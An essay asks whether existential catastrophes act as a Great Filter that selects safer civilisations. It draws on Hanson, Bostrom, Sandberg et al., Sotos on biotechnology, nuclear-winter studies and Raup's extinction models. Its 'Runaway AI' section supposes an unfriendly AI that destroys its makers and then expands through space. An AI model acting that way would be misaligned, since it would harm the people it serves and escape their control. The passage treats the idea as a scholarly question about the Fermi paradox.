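# Existential risk as a filter on civilisations: whether it is any comfort that catastrophes select survivors

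## The Great Filter and the claim that catastrophes select survivors

The Great Filter is the economist Robin Hanson's name for the combined obstacles between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Hanson proposed it in the 1990s to explain why nobody has found a sign of any civilisation but ours. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson infers from this absence that the filter must be enormous, and adds that humanity has passed only part of it. Some of the obstacles are behind us, and the origin of life is the usual candidate. Others may be ahead, and one of those could kill us.

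Most writers on the Filter treat it as a warning, but some people find comfort in it. If many civilisations face dangers that could destroy them, the survivors will tend to be those less inclined to destroy themselves. Perhaps, then, the civilisations that end up shaping the universe will be fairly good ones. This argument has no standard statement, but parts of it appear in writing on the Filter, on what our own survival can tell us, and on the ethics of future generations.

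### Kinds of catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An endurable disaster may be horrible (Bostrom counts a world war with conventional weapons as one), but people can recover from it. A terminal disaster kills its victims or cripples them for good. An existential catastrophe is both terminal and global, and by Bostrom's definition it would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

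Extinction is the most obvious kind of existential catastrophe, and Bostrom calls a sudden extinction a "bang". His other classes leave somebody alive, at least for a time. In a "crunch", human life continues but humanity can never develop much further. In a "shriek", technologically enhanced successors appear but realise only a narrow part of what was possible and desirable. In a "whimper", a successor civilisation gradually loses almost everything we value. A permanent world tyranny could therefore be an existential catastrophe even if billions of healthy people lived under it.

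A non-extinction catastrophe kills a large part of humanity but leaves survivors. In Bostrom's terms, it is endurable if they recover, however many died, and existential if they never do.

The difference between a filter and selection matters for the consoling argument. A filter, with a small f, is any step that only some candidates get through, whether because of their traits or by luck. Selection is a change in the make-up of a group that happens because members with some trait survive more often than members without it. A fair lottery is a filter but doesn't involve selection, because every entrant has the same chance of winning.

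### The silent sky

In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues at the Los Alamos laboratory, "Where is everybody?" The puzzle behind his question, still called the Fermi paradox, is that we intuitively expect intelligent life to be common but see no evidence of it. According to *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), David Viewing was the first to spell out this paradox, in 1975, and critics have objected both to calling it a paradox and to naming it after Fermi.

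The expectation comes mostly from the number of stars. In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) puts about 100 billion in our galaxy and about 10^22 in the observable universe, many with planets, and many of those planets far older than Earth. Distance is not much of an obstacle if a civilisation can build the self-replicating probes Bostrom considers, which land, mine raw materials, build copies of themselves and send the copies on. At a tenth of the speed of light, they could reach every planet in the galaxy within a couple of million years. At a hundredth, they would take perhaps twenty million, still a short time compared with the billions of years that evolution needs.

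Most civilisations may prefer to stay at home, but that would do little to explain why we see none, because a single one that expanded could fill the galaxy. Bostrom can't rule out that every advanced civilisation is hiding from us, but he thinks it unlikely.

So something stops nearly all candidates. The mathematicians Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, write Hanson's inference as a product. Let

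- *N* be the number of planets that could support life, perhaps 10^22;
- *p* be the chance that such a planet produces a civilisation at our present level;
- *q* be the chance that a civilisation at our level goes on to become visible across the universe.

The expected number of visible civilisations is *Npq*, where *p* measures the past filter and *q* the future filter. We see none, so *Npq* is presumably not much more than 1, and *pq* not much more than 10^-22. If only one planet in 10^21 gets as far as we have, *q* could be as high as one in ten. But if one planet in a million gets this far, *q* is at most about 10^-16. The uncomfortable part of Hanson's reasoning is that the easier the steps behind us were, the harder the steps ahead must be.

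Hanson's own arithmetic in *Beware Future Filters* (2010) starts from a smaller count, the more than 10^20 stars that we can see and that are billions of years old. None has given rise to a visible interstellar civilisation, so the filter cuts the number of candidates by at least a factor of 10^20, or twenty powers of ten. Filters multiply, so the natural way to divide one up is by powers of ten. If a tenth of the filter is still ahead of us, that is two powers of ten, a factor of 100, and our chance of getting through is 1% at best. The same sum for other shares looks like this:

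| Share of the filter still ahead | Powers of ten | Our chance of passing, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 1 in 10 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 25% | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |

With Bostrom's figure of 10^22 stars, the chance of survival if a tenth of the filter remains falls to about 0.6%, which makes little difference. Even a small remaining part of the filter makes survival very unlikely.

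The 1% is the chance that Earth starts a visible wave of colonisation, not the chance that humanity survives. Hanson says that either our descendants will almost certainly go on stopping every would-be coloniser for ever, or we face poor odds of lasting long enough to have the choice. A contented civilisation that never leaves home can avoid catastrophe and still fail to pass the Great Filter, though some would call its future a great waste. A civilisation could also pass the Filter after losing everything worth having. To get from "we probably won't spread" to "we will probably die", we must also assume that nearly every civilisation is unlikely to choose to stay at home for ever. Hanson and Bostrom both accept this because life tends to spread wherever it can. That seems reasonable for most civilisations, but it is harder to be sure that 99 in 100 could not share some reason to stay.

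### Why a dead Mars would be good news

If an easy past means a hard future, evidence that the past was easy is bad news. Bostrom applies this reasoning to Mars in an essay whose subtitle expresses the hope that the search for extraterrestrial life finds nothing. If life arose on Mars independently of life on Earth, two origins in one solar system would suggest millions across the galaxy. The origin of life could then not be the great obstacle, and more of the filter would have to lie in later steps. Fossil bacteria would still leave many of those steps in our past as candidates, such as the step from simple cells to complex ones, which took some 1.8 billion years on Earth. Fossil vertebrates would rule out nearly all of these too, which Bostrom thinks would be by far the worst news a newspaper had ever printed. The argument depends on the two origins being independent, because microbes that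 had travelled from one planet to the other on a rock would be little evidence of how often life begins.

The best candidate so far for a trace of ancient Martian microbes is a rock sample that NASA's Perseverance rover took from a dry riverbed, according to JPL's *NASA Says Mars Rover Discovered Potential Biosignature Last Year* (2025). The organic molecules described in Inyama's *A Mars rover found organic carbon just sitting on a rock* (2026) could come from life or from ordinary chemistry, and only samples returned to Earth can settle which. NASA gave up its earlier return mission over cost and will spend 2027 looking for another way, while China plans to launch its own mission in 2028 and return samples in 2031, according to Smith's *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (2026).

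Verendel and Häggström tested whether a positive result would really be bad news. They split *p* into *r*, the chance that a suitable planet gets as far as simple life, and *s*, the chance that simple life gets as far as us. They then chose a prior, meaning a spread of belief over *r*, *s* and *q* before any evidence, and calculated how finding simple life on one other planet would change the expected value of *q*. Under a prior that treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the discovery sharply lowers the expected value of *q*, as Bostrom expects. The same happens under a prior that gives equal weight to every power of ten down to 10^-100, and so puts more weight on very small chances.

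Both of those priors treat the three difficulties as independent. Verendel and Häggström's last prior makes them rise and fall together, on the idea that a universe may be generally friendly or hostile to complexity. Under this prior, finding life *raises* the expected value of *q*, because life elsewhere is a sign that we live in a friendly universe. Verendel and Häggström consider perfect correlation too extreme to be a very good choice, and I don't think the result offers much relief in any case. If *r*, *s* and *q* are all equal and *N* is 10^22, the silence alone confines each of them to less than roughly one in twenty million, so the discovery would raise the expected value of *q* but leave it terribly low. The exercise does show that the Mars argument needs a premise about how the difficulties of different steps are related, and nobody has much evidence on that.

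### How much the silence proves

The strength of the warning also depends on how surprising the silence is. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that it should hardly surprise us at all. Their target is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors:

$$N = R_* f_p n_e f_l f_i f_c L$$

Here *N* counts civilisations, not planets as before. The factors are the rate of star formation, the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets per star with planets, the fraction of those on which life appears, the fraction of living planets that develop intelligence, the fraction of intelligent civilisations that become detectable, and the number of years they stay detectable. People usually use a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues object that a single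 number implies complete certainty, when we are very uncertain about the origin of life.

In their toy example, nine unknown factors could each be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. The best guess for each is 0.1, and multiplying nine of these gives one chance in a billion per star. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars we would then expect 100 civilisations, and the probability of an empty galaxy would be about 4 × 10^-44, which makes the silence a paradox. But if one draws each factor at random from its range, multiplies them, and repeats this many times, the galaxy comes out empty in about 21% of cases. The only difference is that the second calculation includes the uncertainty about each factor, so several of them can be small together.

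"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" applies ranges that reflect current science to the Drake equation. The range for how often life begins is extremely wide, a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten with a standard deviation of fifty powers. The average number of civilisations per galaxy is 27 million, yet there is a 52% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. Accounting for the lack of any sign of other civilisations raises the 38% to between 39% and 85%, depending on which observations one counts. Failing to hear radio signals from nearby stars barely changes it, whereas the absence of settlers in our part of the galaxy raises it a great deal.

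The important result for Hanson's warning is which factor's estimate changes most. Silence implies that the product of the factors is small, and this mainly lowers the estimate of whichever factor could already have been tiny. In the calculation that uses the absence of settlers, the median for the fraction of planets with life drops from 0.64 to 3 × 10^-38, while the median lifetime of civilisations stays at about a million years. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct. They think there may well be an enormous filter, but that it is probably behind us.

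This reassurance depends heavily on the very wide range assumed for the origin of life. If life appears on at least one habitable planet in a hundred and the other ranges stay the same, *N* is at least 10^-7 even with every factor at its lowest value. That is a thousand times above the 10^-10 at which Sandberg and colleagues count us as alone in the observable universe, so the 38% probability that we are alone falls to zero. The lifetime of civilisations then becomes the most uncertain factor in the equation, which revives the worry about the future. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusion can change if the uncertainty about past steps shrinks below about seven powers of ten.

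One argument for a high figure is that life seems to have started fairly soon after the Earth cooled. But this evidence is limited by an observation selection effect, which arises because only those who exist can observe anything. Whether life is common or rare in the universe, every observer will find that life began on their own planet, and perhaps that it began early enough to leave time for observers to evolve. People disagree about how much we can still learn from life's early start on Earth, and I would not put much weight on it in either direction.

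A more unsettling reply comes from Katja Grace's undergraduate thesis. Hanson reports that she examined the three main ways of reasoning about which observer one might be, and found that all three make the future filter larger than we would otherwise think. On one of them, we should lean towards universes that contain more beings in our position. There are many such beings if civilisations like ours are common and nearly all of them later fail, and few if civilisations like ours are rare. This reasoning therefore favours a universe in which nearly all civilisations like ours fail. Whether it is sound remains contested.

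A recent model gives another reason not to be surprised by the lack of contact. In *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, Spahn and Teufl (2026) simulate planets on which life arises, develops, dies out or reaches a space age at various rates, and they count life as detectable only within a limited distance. Across a wide range of settings, the median probability of contact is below 0.42. It is below 0.06 if planets typically take about 4.5 billion years to reach a space age, as Earth did. If contact was never likely, its absence is only weak evidence that we are doomed.

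Hanson also thinks that almost all of the filter is probably in our past, perhaps at the origin of life. He disagrees with Sandberg and colleagues about how much to worry about the remainder, saying "I'm not willing to bet our future on that." This seems right to me, because even a 10% chance that a tenth of the filter lies ahead adds nearly ten percentage points to the chance that we never get through.

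### The consoling argument

The argument for comfort can take the same picture as its starting point. Stated in steps, it runs:

1. Civilisations differ in how prone they are to destroy themselves.
2. The more prone ones vanish more often.
3. So the survivors are, on average, safer than the civilisations that started out.
4. So we may take comfort.

The astronomer Carl Sagan held a version of it, on which civilisations either destroy themselves or learn to live peaceably.

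Steps 1 to 3 are close to arithmetic. If 1,000 civilisations start out, half of them cautious, with a 10% chance of destroying themselves each century, and half reckless, with a 50% chance, the average risk is 30%. After three centuries, about 365 cautious civilisations and 63 reckless ones remain. The cautious now make up 85% of the group, and the average risk has fallen to about 16%. If all 1,000 had started with the same 30% risk, 343 would have survived, each still with a 30% risk. So step 1 is essential, and it has to hold for the particular disaster, because the survivors of a disaster that destroys civilisations regardless of their character were merely lucky.

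The Filter also casts doubt on a premise that the list leaves unstated, that there are many civilisations for catastrophes to select among. If almost the whole filter is behind us, there may be nobody else in the observable universe. Bostrom points out that the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many civilisations, but those beyond our horizon can never visit us or hear from us. If instead many civilisations reach our stage, Hanson's inference applies and nearly all of them get no further. The survivors might then be very safe, but there would be 99 or more failures for each of them, and our own prospects would be poor.

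Even where steps 1 to 3 hold, step 4 doesn't follow from them without further premises, and there are three gaps to fill.

One mistake is to apply what is true of the group to a single member. In the example, the average risk fell by almost half only because some civilisations died, and none became any safer. A civilisation that doesn't know whether it is cautious or reckless faces the same danger as before, and it learns nothing about itself from the fact that the eventual survivors will tend to be cautious.

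A civilisation that survives is not necessarily a good one. Selection of this kind favours whatever keeps a civilisation from destroying itself, which might be wisdom or something much worse. A world government with total surveillance could be excellent at preventing anyone from building a doomsday weapon, but Bostrom counts a permanent regime of roughly that sort as an existential risk in its own right.

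A species can also last without its members faring well. It can persist for a very long time through famine, war and oppression, and a population's recovery from a disaster does nothing for those who died in it.

People draw comfort from this picture in five ways, not all of which depend on selection:

1. The survivors will be wiser, because catastrophe weeds out the reckless.
2. We have survived so far, which suggests that we are among the safer civilisations or that the dangers are smaller than they look.
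3. The species will go on, even if a disaster kills most of the people alive at the time.
4. Catastrophe ends the worst futures as well as the best ones, so an extinct humanity at least escapes centuries of misery or tyranny.
5. Others will fill the space we leave, so the universe need not lose much if we fail.

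## Which catastrophes could stop almost every civilisation

Most disasters like nuclear war and climate change would, on their own, destroy too few civilisations to be the future part of the Great Filter. Alexander (2014), in *Don’t fear the Filter*, points out that the filter must let almost nobody through. Suppose a billion civilisations reach our stage and 99% of them destroy themselves. Ten million would still get through, and we ought to see some of them. For the expected number of survivors to fall below one, more than 999,999,999 of the billion would have to fail. Climate change might ruin a tenth of all civilisations, or even nine-tenths, but some would cut their emissions in time.

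To be the filter, a disaster has to strike nearly all civilisations at about our stage, destroy almost all of them, and leave no visible successor. The last condition matters because the filter described in *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) blocks lasting life of any kind, so a successor that expanded would have passed it even if the species that built the civilisation had died out.

The failure rate needed to explain the silence depends on how many civilisations reach our stage. If only a hundred ever do, a 99% failure rate is enough. *The Great Filter* (Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra, 2026) includes an illustration of Hanson's with eleven requirements: nine hard biological steps, a suitable star and planet to start with, and the avoidance of self-destruction. If each has a 1% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them is 10^-22, or about one success among all the stars in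 the observable universe. A 99% rate of self-destruction then accounts for only two of the filter's twenty-two powers of ten.

### Natural disasters and second chances

Asteroids could not stop almost every civilisation because they strike at random. Bostrom argues that even if impacts and supervolcanoes destroyed many civilisations, others would escape by luck, and some of those would go on to colonise space. Impacts large enough to kill everybody are also extremely rare. In 2022 Jean-Marc Salotti put the chance that a comet or asteroid ends humanity within a century at about 2 in a trillion. Gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from distant stellar explosions, reach much further and may have prevented complex life near the crowded centres of galaxies. But in *Fermi and Lotka*, Peacock (2018) doubts that they are lethal everywhere. They could also hit a species at any point in its history.

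Peacock knows of no single hazard that would kill with near certainty at the same stage on almost every habitable planet, and suggests that the filter is a long series of survivable dangers. The model is Lotka's law, Alfred Lotka's 1926 finding that the share of scientists with *n* publications falls off roughly as 0.6/*n*². Peacock proposes that the share of species that survive *n* threats falls off in a similar way. On that curve, species would have to face about 24,500 threats before only one in a billion survived. If each threat instead killed half of the species that met it, regardless of what they had survived before, thirty threats would be enough. Many moderate dangers can certainly add up to a filter, but Peacock offers the power law only as a working hypothesis, and the number of threats needed depends heavily on the curve chosen.

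Some disasters that kill every human might still not be filters. In *Two Types of Future Filters*, Hanson argues that a catastrophe is only a delay if life can try again. Earth should stay habitable for another 1.5 billion years. Even the loss of most animals and plants would leave complex cells and sexual reproduction in place, and Hanson sees no step in the past half billion years hard enough to stop evolution from producing something like us a second time. This is a good reason to discount asteroids as a filter, but a weaker reason to discount a disaster that every technological species brings on itself. If a new technological species arose every hundred million years, Earth would get about fifteen more attempts, which would improve its odds by a factor of fifteen at most and help little if the odds are one in a billion.

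Obstacles to expansion may meet the demand for near-universality better than catastrophes do. Wilman and colleagues describe a class of "logistic" solutions, in which technology, energy or biology makes visible colonisation far harder than we suppose. If travel between the stars were impracticable, no civilisation could escape that limit by luck. Hanson's own candidate is a world government that forbids expansion for fear that the colonists would one day outgrow it. Such a ban would leave no visible successor, but it would have to hold on almost every world for as long as anyone there could build a starship. Hanson finds that unlikely, though perhaps no more so than the death of all life on a planet.

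### Biotechnology in many hands

Engineered pandemics are a stronger candidate, because every technological species could come to face them in the same way. Sotos (2018) argues in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* that anything that evolves must pass on information, that errors in copying this information will cause genetic disease, and that intelligent beings will want to cure it, which takes skills that can also be used to cause it.

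Sotos then asks how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. Let *E* be the number of people or groups with the means to end civilisation, and *P* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. The probability that civilisation is still going after *y* years is

$$C(y) = (1-P)^{Ey}$$

Half of all civilisations will have ended after about 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. "Ended" here means that a civilisation can no longer communicate across space, so some of its members may still be alive. Sotos sets *E* for Earth today at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. For us to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, each leader's yearly chance of ending our civilisation would have to be no more than 0.035%.

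Biotechnology could raise *E* enormously. To gauge roughly how far, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for papers on genetic techniques from 2008 to 2015 and found more than 1.5 million author names, about 180,000 of them on five or more papers. Most of these people could not build a dangerous organism, but the pool of people with relevant skills is large. If 10,000 people had the means to end civilisation and each had a one-in-ten-million chance of using them in any given year, the risk of civilisation ending within ten years would be 1%.

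By the same formula, if a million people can each destroy their civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so in any year, the median civilisation lasts about 700 years. After 56,000 years, or 80 median lifetimes, only one civilisation in 10^24 remains. A filter that strong is more than enough to explain why we see no other civilisations.

This result depends on the strong assumptions that every attack succeeds, the attackers act independently, and *E* and *P* never change. An earlier model by Joshua Cooper, which Sotos generalises, shows how much the first assumption matters. Cooper gave each of ten billion people a yearly chance of one in ten million of releasing a pathogen that kills about half the population, and let the population regrow between attacks. Humanity lasted 8,000 years on average. With the same numbers, Sotos's formula, in which a single attack always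 ends the civilisation, gives an average lifetime of about nine hours.

Sotos responds to the objection that someone would develop a defence by arguing that there may be a very large number of possible attacks, each needing its own remedy. A remedy also helps only if people can make and distribute it in time. This may well be true for one civilisation over a few centuries, but a filter requires it to remain true on practically every world for tens of thousands of years.

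Differences between civilisations are a bigger problem for the result. Sotos notes that a civilisation whose members vary in how dangerous they are does worse than the average suggests, because one member bent on destruction is enough to end it. Variation between civilisations instead raises the number that survive. Suppose that one civilisation in a million had members a thousand times less likely to attack. About 95% of these careful civilisations would survive the 56,000 years, so out of a billion civilisations nearly a thousand would remain, where the uniform model leaves none. Sotos makes a good case that biotechnology is dangerous to us, but a much weaker one that no civilisation survives it.

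### Falling birth rates

A civilisation might also end without violence. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, proposes depopulation as the filter. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 that keeps a population steady. Dougan fits a curve to this decline and extends it until fertility settles at about 1.35 in the 2200s. In this projection, world population peaks at 10.3 billion in 2084, falls to about 2 billion by 2200, and drops below 10,000 around the year 3000. If fertility worldwide settled at 0.6, Dougan's figure for South Korea, the population would drop below 10,000 as early as 2434.

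Dougan expects the same of other species if they have few natural enemies, keep most of their infants alive, can control reproduction, and live well enough that having children becomes a lower priority. Many technological species would plausibly meet all four conditions.

The weak point in Dougan's argument is the claim that the decline never reverses. Dougan considers a population that stabilises and one that oscillates, as hardship makes people want children again, but rejects both for lack of evidence. Dougan also expects people to refuse artificial remedies such as cloning on ethical grounds. Dougan says no advanced economy has reversed falling fertility, but that evidence covers a few decades and the forecast runs for centuries. The forecast also treats humanity as a single population with one birth rate. If 10 million people belonged to communities that kept growing by 1% a year, they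 would number about 1.4 billion after 500 years, when Dougan forecasts a total human population of roughly 10 million. Children don't always keep their parents' habits, so this minority might shrink as well. But the filter requires that no such minority lasts on any of a billion worlds, and that none of those worlds ever accepts an artificial remedy.

### Runaway AI

An AI that destroys its makers may not meet the third condition, because the AI is itself a successor. It seems to meet the first two, since every advanced civilisation might try to build one, and a machine much cleverer than its makers might leave them no second chance.

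Gregory Lewis develops this objection in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter*, where "UFAI" means unfriendly AI, an AI whose goals are bad for the people around it. Lewis starts from Hanson's passing remark that the disaster ahead can't be an unfriendly super-AI, since that should be visible, and credits Katja Grace with a fuller treatment. The usual fear is that such an AI would use everything within reach for its own purposes. It would have no reason to stop at one planet, so it would expand across space much as a colonising species would. If civilisations like ours were common and usually fell to such AIs, we should see the AIs spreading, or they would already have reached Earth and we wouldn't be here to look.

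It follows that the more confident someone is that most of the filter lies ahead, the less likely they should think it is that expanding AI is the main danger. Anyone convinced that it is the main danger should think most of the filter is behind us.

One reply is that an AI might expand at almost the speed of light. If it crossed the galaxy at 99.9% of that speed, its first light would reach the far side only about a hundred years before it did, so hardly anyone would see it before it arrived. But then most civilisations that see an empty sky should have arisen early in cosmic history, before others had taken the available planets. Many habitable planets are billions of years older than ours, and an AI from any of them could have taken Earth long before humans evolved. Great speed doesn't explain why this hasn't happened. The strength of this objection depends on whether we did arise late,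 which is hard to judge from a single example.

Another reply is that the AI might want very little. It could spend its existence stimulating its own reward signal or, as Dougan holds, remain a tool and stop operating once its users die out. Either kind of AI would satisfy the condition about successors, but almost no AI could be expansive, since a single expansive one could fill a galaxy. Wilman and colleagues also mention "deadly probes", which extend the fear of unaligned AI to machines that threaten life across space. Alexander's doubt about alien exterminators applies here, because a superintelligent civilisation ought to be able to detect and deal with such threats.

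None of this makes AI safe for us. *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* argues that the empty sky is reassuring, but its argument depends entirely on the assumption that humanity is nothing special among civilisations. If we are alone in the observable universe, as Sandberg and colleagues think quite possible, nobody else has ever built an AI and the silence is no evidence of what ours would do. Lewis allows for this case, in which a planet might have a vanishingly small chance of producing intelligent life, and that life might then have only one chance in ten of getting safely past AI.

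### How a nuclear war would kill

A nuclear war would kill through blast and heat, through radioactive fallout, and through famine. The three differ greatly in how far they reach.

A one-megaton warhead, several times more powerful than the average one today, would knock down most houses over about 155 square kilometres. The world has roughly 12,000 warheads. If all of them were that powerful and the areas they destroyed did not overlap, the total would be under 2 million square kilometres, little more than 1% of the world's land. A real war would destroy a much smaller area. According to one 2023 calculation, a Russian first strike could destroy at most about 65,000 square kilometres, roughly 70% of the area of Portugal. That is enough to wreck several countries, but most of the world's people live outside the range of any blast.

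Fallout spreads much further. A warhead that explodes at ground level throws up earth and makes it radioactive, and the wind carries the dust. A one-megaton explosion of this kind could expose about 8,000 square kilometres to 100 rads an hour, and a dose of about 400 rads kills roughly half of those who receive it. Twelve thousand such explosions could in theory cover about two-thirds of the world's land. But the radiation drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time since the explosion, so after two weeks it is about a thousandth of its level at one hour, and people in shelters can begin to come out. Warheads aimed at cities would mostly explode in the air, because this spreads the blast more widely, and an air burst leaves little fallout nearby. Most of the southern hemisphere would probably escape dangerous levels of fallout.

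Famine after a nuclear war could reach everybody. Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of the fires might lift it into the stratosphere, where it would block sunlight for years because no rain would wash it out. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues simulated 150 million tonnes of soot, their estimate for a war that used most of the American and Russian arsenals, and found that the world cooled by 7 to 8 °C for several years. A newer climate model gave similar results in 2019.

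Scientists still disagree about whether that much soot would get so high. In 2018 a group at the Los Alamos laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, modelled the fires from a limited regional war and concluded that global cooling was unlikely. Robock's group challenged the model's assumptions. Smoke from large wildfires has since reached the stratosphere, which shows that smoke can rise that high, but not how much soot a burning city would send up.

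The main study of how nuclear war would affect food supplies, by Lili Xia and colleagues in 2022, estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The estimates assume that international food trade stops, and they leave out most of the ways farmers might adapt, such as using greenhouses or growing crops that tolerate cold.

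With 150 million tonnes of soot, the world would have about 1,080 kilocalories per person per day in the second year, even if nobody wasted food and people ate all the edible livestock feed. An average body uses slightly more than that at rest, so everyone would eventually starve if the food were shared equally. But nobody expects equal sharing. In the same scenario, Australia's main crops and fisheries would yield about 24% more calories than usual. Countries that could feed themselves would probably do so, and billions of people elsewhere would die.

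This is the main reason most analysts expect some people to survive. If only one person in a million lived, about 8,000 people would remain. Luke Oman, who co-wrote Robock's 2007 study, guessed that even 150 million tonnes of soot would carry only a 0.001% to 0.01% chance of human extinction. His guess is telling because he accepts the severe version of nuclear winter.

There are reasons to be less sure. Starving refugees could overwhelm the places that still had food. Survivors who lost modern farming might not know how to live by hunting and gathering. Governments fighting for their existence might also release biological weapons. Arsenals could grow again, since the world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads at the height of the Cold War, when it was much poorer.

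### How likely a nuclear war is to end humanity

Published estimates of the existential risk from nuclear war differ by a factor of more than a million. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put it at about 1 in 1,000 over the next century. Vasco Grilo, who has written about the cost-effectiveness of reducing such risks, estimated 5.93 × 10^-12 per year. A 2022 forecasting tournament asked participants, including experts on nuclear risk and superforecasters with strong records of predicting world events, whether nuclear war would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people.

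| Estimate | Outcome | Chance | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe | 0.1% over a century | Personal judgement |
| Nuclear experts in the tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.55% by 2100 | Median of 13 forecasts |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 0.074% by 2100 | Median of 88 forecasts |
| Grilo | Extinction | About 0.00000006% over a century | Calculation from war records and a chain of probabilities |

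Grilo's figure is the geometric mean of two estimates of the yearly extinction risk, meaning the square root of their product. The first estimate, 6.36 × 10^-14, is extrapolated from deaths in past wars. The second, 5.53 × 10^-10, is the product of a 1.31% yearly chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war, a 4.22% chance that this leads to too little food for the world as a whole, and a one in a million chance that such a famine ends in extinction.

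The first two numbers in the chain imply about a 5% chance per century of a global nuclear famine. Given that 5%, the estimates differ over how often such a famine would end in an existential catastrophe. Ord's estimate and the superforecasters' both imply about one time in fifty, and the nuclear experts' implies about one in eight. Grilo's figure is one in a million.

That last number is hard to defend. Grilo bases it on the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, which implies roughly a one-in-a-million chance of extinction in any given year. Critics object that this is the risk in an average year, while the question is about the worst famine in history. Grilo answers that modern humans have so much spare capacity that a famine would only put them in the position of an ordinary mammal. Oman's guess is ten to a hundred times higher, but using it would still keep the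 yearly risk below one in ten million. Taking the geometric mean of the two calculations also lowers the result, since a simple average would be almost fifty times higher.

A more general criticism is that a very small risk estimate from a model mostly reflects confidence in the model. If there is a 10% chance that Grilo has missed something and that the true risk is at least one in 100,000, the overall risk is at least one in a million, whatever result the calculation gives. Grilo accepts that one should average over such doubts but thinks they are much smaller than 10%. Forecasters, meanwhile, have no record of predicting human extinction, and those who want to express "very unlikely" may write down 0.1% with no real grounds for choosing it over 0.0001%.

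The estimates also cover different outcomes. Grilo's covers near-term extinction, whereas Ord's also includes futures in which people survive but never recover what they have lost. Critics of Grilo think most of the danger lies in those futures. A war that destroyed several major powers could end international cooperation, trigger the release of engineered diseases, or leave a dictatorship in control of the world just as powerful AI arrives, and that dictatorship might then make its rule permanent. Grilo replies that a full recovery is very likely, and that anyone worried about permanent tyranny should work on it directly. The second point is about where to spend money and doesn't settle how large the indirect risk is. The risk of direct extinction could therefore be very low while the risk of existential catastrophe is much higher, and the evidence for the low figure is considerably better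 than the evidence about recovery.

Even on Ord's estimate, the risk is far too low to be the Great Filter. If every civilisation faced a 1-in-1,000 risk each century, it would take about two million years to reduce a billion civilisations to one. By then, on the faster of Bostrom's two estimates, probes from a single civilisation could have filled its galaxy. The risk is close to negligible as a filter on a billion civilisations, but for any one of them, a 1-in-1,000 chance per century of losing its whole future would still be among the most serious dangers it faced.

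## When a catastrophe selects for a trait and when it only kills

The first of the five comforts is that catastrophe weeds out reckless civilisations and leaves the wiser ones. This is true only if wisdom is what keeps a civilisation alive. A disaster may instead kill at random, or spare civilisations with a trait other than wisdom that protects against that particular disaster. Survivors may also share a trait that protects nobody but tends to accompany one that does.

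Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology, used a child's toy to explain how a trait can become common among survivors without helping them survive. The toy holds balls of several sizes, and all the smallest ones happen to be green. When a child shakes it, the balls fall through layers with progressively smaller holes, and only the smallest reach the bottom. The balls at the bottom are all green, but they got there because they were small. If wisdom is like the colour, it will become more common among the survivors of a catastrophe only where it happens to accompany something that protects them.

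The word "wise" is also hard to apply to a civilisation. Sandberg, in *Civilizational Virtue, Civilizational Autonomy, and Existential Risks*, considers whether a whole civilisation can have virtues, and notes that even the idea of virtue in smaller groups is fairly new and somewhat contested. A civilisation's survival depends on what its members do, and the same behaviour can have different causes. For example, a government may hold back from nuclear war because its leaders are wise or because they are frightened.

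### Bad genes or bad luck

Biologists have argued over a similar question about species. Darwin thought the species alive in each period had "beaten their predecessors in the race for life". In *Extinction* (1981), the palaeontologist David Raup suggested that most extinction may not be selective, and chance may explain many of the changes in which kinds of animals and plants exist.

Raup's 1991 article, also called *Extinction*, takes the dinosaurs as an example. They lived alongside mammals for about 140 million years, until a mass extinction killed all of them except the birds, while some mammals, including our ancestors, survived. Dinosaurs and mammals differ in so many ways that almost any difference can serve as an explanation, and people have blamed the dinosaurs' size, stupidity and poor control of body temperature. But Raup finds no hard evidence that the dinosaurs were inferior,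 other than their extinction. The comforting idea that wise civilisations survive catastrophes is similarly circular if survival is our only evidence that the survivors are wise.

Raup's book on extinction distinguishes three kinds. In a "field of bullets", death is a matter of luck. Under "fair game", the better-adapted species survive, as Darwin supposed. Under "wanton extinction", the survivors have something in common other than being better adapted to their normal surroundings. Diatoms, which are tiny algae, may be an example of wanton extinction. Many can wait out a lean season as spores, and this may have carried them through the long darkness after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. If so, they survived because an ability that had evolved for ordinary lean seasons happened to help after the impact.

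A group with more species is more likely to survive even when extinction is random. *The expected loss of feature diversity (versus phylogenetic diversity) following rapid extinction* sets out the "field of bullets" model, in the simple form of which every species has the same chance *s* of surviving, whatever happens to the others. A group of *n* species then has a chance of 1 − (1 − *s*)^n of keeping at least one. If *s* is 10%, a lone species has a 10% chance and a group of twenty has about 88%. A civilisation on twenty planets would have the same advantage over a civilisation on one, however foolish its members were, provided that disasters struck each planet independently.

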